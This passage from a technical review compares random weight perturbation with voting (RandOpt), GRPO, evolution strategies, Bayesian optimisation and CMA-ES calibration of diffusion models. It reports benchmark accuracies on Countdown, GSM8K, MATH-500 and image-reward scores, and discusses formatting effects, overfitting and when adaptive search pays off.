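| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, Countdown | 64.8% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 75.6% | 85.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 90.2% | 89.5% |

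RandOpt, which votes over 50 answers, usually beat GRPO and the evolution strategy when those gave a single answer. When the model from the evolution strategy also voted over 50 answers, it did better than RandOpt in 26 of the 42 combinations of model and task in the full results and worse in 15. Adaptive search was therefore only slightly ahead of random search. The GRPO figures are less certain, since three studies report 14.8%, 27.5% and 56.4% for the 1.5B Qwen model on Countdown.

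Voting takes 50 times as much compute per answer as using a single model. To avoid this, Gan and Isola trained the original model on answers from the 50 selected models. For the 1.5B Qwen model on GSM8K, the resulting single model scored 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the vote and 58.8% for the original model. The extra training took about 2% as much compute as the search.

Much of RandOpt's gain, and part of GRPO's, came from formatting. The GSM8K checker accepts an answer only after a certain marker, which the original model often left out. In an analysis of the 3B Qwen model, RandOpt gained 19.0 points by fixing the format of answers that were already right and 12.3 points by correcting wrong ones, so formatting accounted for about 60% of the gain. But these figures imply that the original model scored only about 56%, not the 79.8% in the table. The checker was probably stricter in this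 analysis, so the 60% share may not apply to the main results.

### Does RandOpt find better models?

RandOpt's gains may come more from the vote than from the changed weights. It raised the 0.5B Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.9% to 54.1%, even though almost none of the randomly changed models matched the original on that benchmark.

Dufour and colleagues tested this by leaving the weights unchanged. Each of their candidates is the original model with a fixed random number added to each token's logit, so one candidate might slightly prefer "therefore" and another "so". They then select 50 candidates and take a vote, as RandOpt does. The table shows accuracy for OLMo 3 7B, along with a plain vote over 50 ordinary random answers without selection. USPTO is a test of classifying chemical reactions.

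| Task | Original | RandOpt | Random logit changes | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

On this model, most of RandOpt's gain on the mathematics tasks comes from voting over varied answers. Selection helped more on USPTO and with weaker models, whose random answers are often too poor to vote on. Gan and Isola had found a much smaller benefit from the plain vote, which scored 66.8% on Countdown with the same model. The two studies used different sampling settings, which probably explains the conflict. There may still be useful models near the original one, but the accuracy gains are not good evidence for them.

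Beck and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for program search. On circle packing, an evolution strategy on the weights of a 20-billion-parameter model raised the average score of its programs but lowered the best score. When the learning rate was set to zero, so that the search only tried random weight changes, the best program scored higher. Ordinary sampling from the unchanged model did better still, and editing the best program so far did best. An evolution strategy maximises the average reward of its candidates, which is the wrong target for someone who needs only one excellent program.

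### Looking for one strong model

A single model takes much less compute to run than 50, and finding one is a harder test of the search because voting can't make up for a poor choice. In August 2026, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues tried Bayesian optimisation in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* They picked 64 random directions in weight space and searched only combinations of these, keeping the total change the same length as RandOpt's. A statistical model predicts the scores of untested combinations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search then tries a combination that looks promising or informative.

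| Qwen2.5 model and task | Original | RandOpt, 1,000 models | Bayesian optimisation, 200 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Countdown | 0.4% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| 1.5B, Countdown | 12.2% | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| 3B, Countdown | 15.5% | 18.9% | 19.7% |
| 0.5B, GSM8K | 43.8% | 44.0% | 43.9% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 61.5% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 41.0% | 39.8% | 40.4% |

Bayesian optimisation matched RandOpt with a fifth of the evaluations. It clearly beat RandOpt only with the smallest model on Countdown, where good changes are rarest, and the other differences are within the variation between runs. Random draws from the same 64 directions did no better than RandOpt, so the gain came from using earlier scores, not from searching fewer dimensions. Spectral Evolution Search showed the same pattern on image noise.

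The search also overfitted its 200 selection questions. On MATH-500, it found models with higher selection scores than those from any other method, but they did slightly worse than the original model on new questions. In one GSM8K run, after selection scores passed about 80%, they rose another eight points with no improvement on held-out questions.

Luck alone could produce a gap that large. An accuracy of 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points, so if the models' errors were independent, the luckiest of 200 equally good models would score about 8 points above its true accuracy. Using 1,000 questions for selection raised the accuracy of both the best and the worst runs by more than two points.

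### Calibrating image models with CMA-ES

Evolution strategies work best when changing a few numbers has a large effect. In *Calibri*, Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues (2026) found such numbers in diffusion transformers, the type of network behind FLUX and most recent image generators. These networks consist of many similar blocks, each adding its output to a running result. Multiplying one block's output by a constant often improved the images, and removing some blocks raised the ImageReward score.

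Calibri uses CMA-ES to tune all the multipliers together (57 to 114 for FLUX). With 114 multipliers, the full covariance matrix has only 6,555 distinct entries, so the search can learn how the multipliers interact. Each round tries about 20 settings and scores each one on images for 16 prompts. The longest FLUX search ran for 960 rounds, or roughly 300,000 images if each setting gets one image per prompt. The search only has to run once, and every later image benefits from it.

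| Model | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Network evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 11.41 → 13.48 | 1.15 → 1.18 | 30 → 15 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.15 → 14.10 | 1.10 → 1.17 | 80 → 30 |
| Qwen-Image | 11.26 → 12.95 | 1.16 → 1.18 | 100 → 30 |

HPSv3, the reward that guided the search, rose much more than ImageReward, which the search did not use. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to HPSv3. People preferred the calibrated images, though by less than the HPSv3 scores might suggest. For FLUX, they chose the calibrated image 52% of the time and the original 41%.

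Tokhchukov and colleagues also compared Calibri with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains about 100,000 times as many parameters. With PickScore as the reward, Calibri raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 22.40 to 23.13, Flow-GRPO raised it to 23.78, and applying both raised it to 23.93. These comparisons do not show how much of Calibri's gain random multipliers would achieve.

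### When adaptation pays

Random search needs about 3/δ draws for a 95% chance of success, where δ is the density of good solutions. That is about five draws at a density of 64%, which leaves little reason to use anything more complicated. An adaptive search becomes attractive when the density is one in 100,000, because random search then needs about 300,000 draws.

Besides low density, evolution needs variations on a good candidate to beat fresh draws more often than chance. On the Heilbronn problem, editing a good program kept improving it, but on Oved and colleagues' other four tasks, writing a new program worked almost as well. The feedback can decide whether variations have this advantage. On TravelPlanner, evolution lost to best-of-N when it had only scores and won easily when it had comments.

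A user can run a small test before choosing between independent sampling and adaptation. After 50 independent draws, the next one has a 1 in 51 chance of beating the best so far. If 20 variations on the best candidate were no better than fresh draws, three or more would beat it only about 2% of the time, so three successes are good evidence that adaptation will help. If a variation takes six times as much compute as a fresh draw, as in program search, it also needs to succeed about six times as often to be worthwhile.
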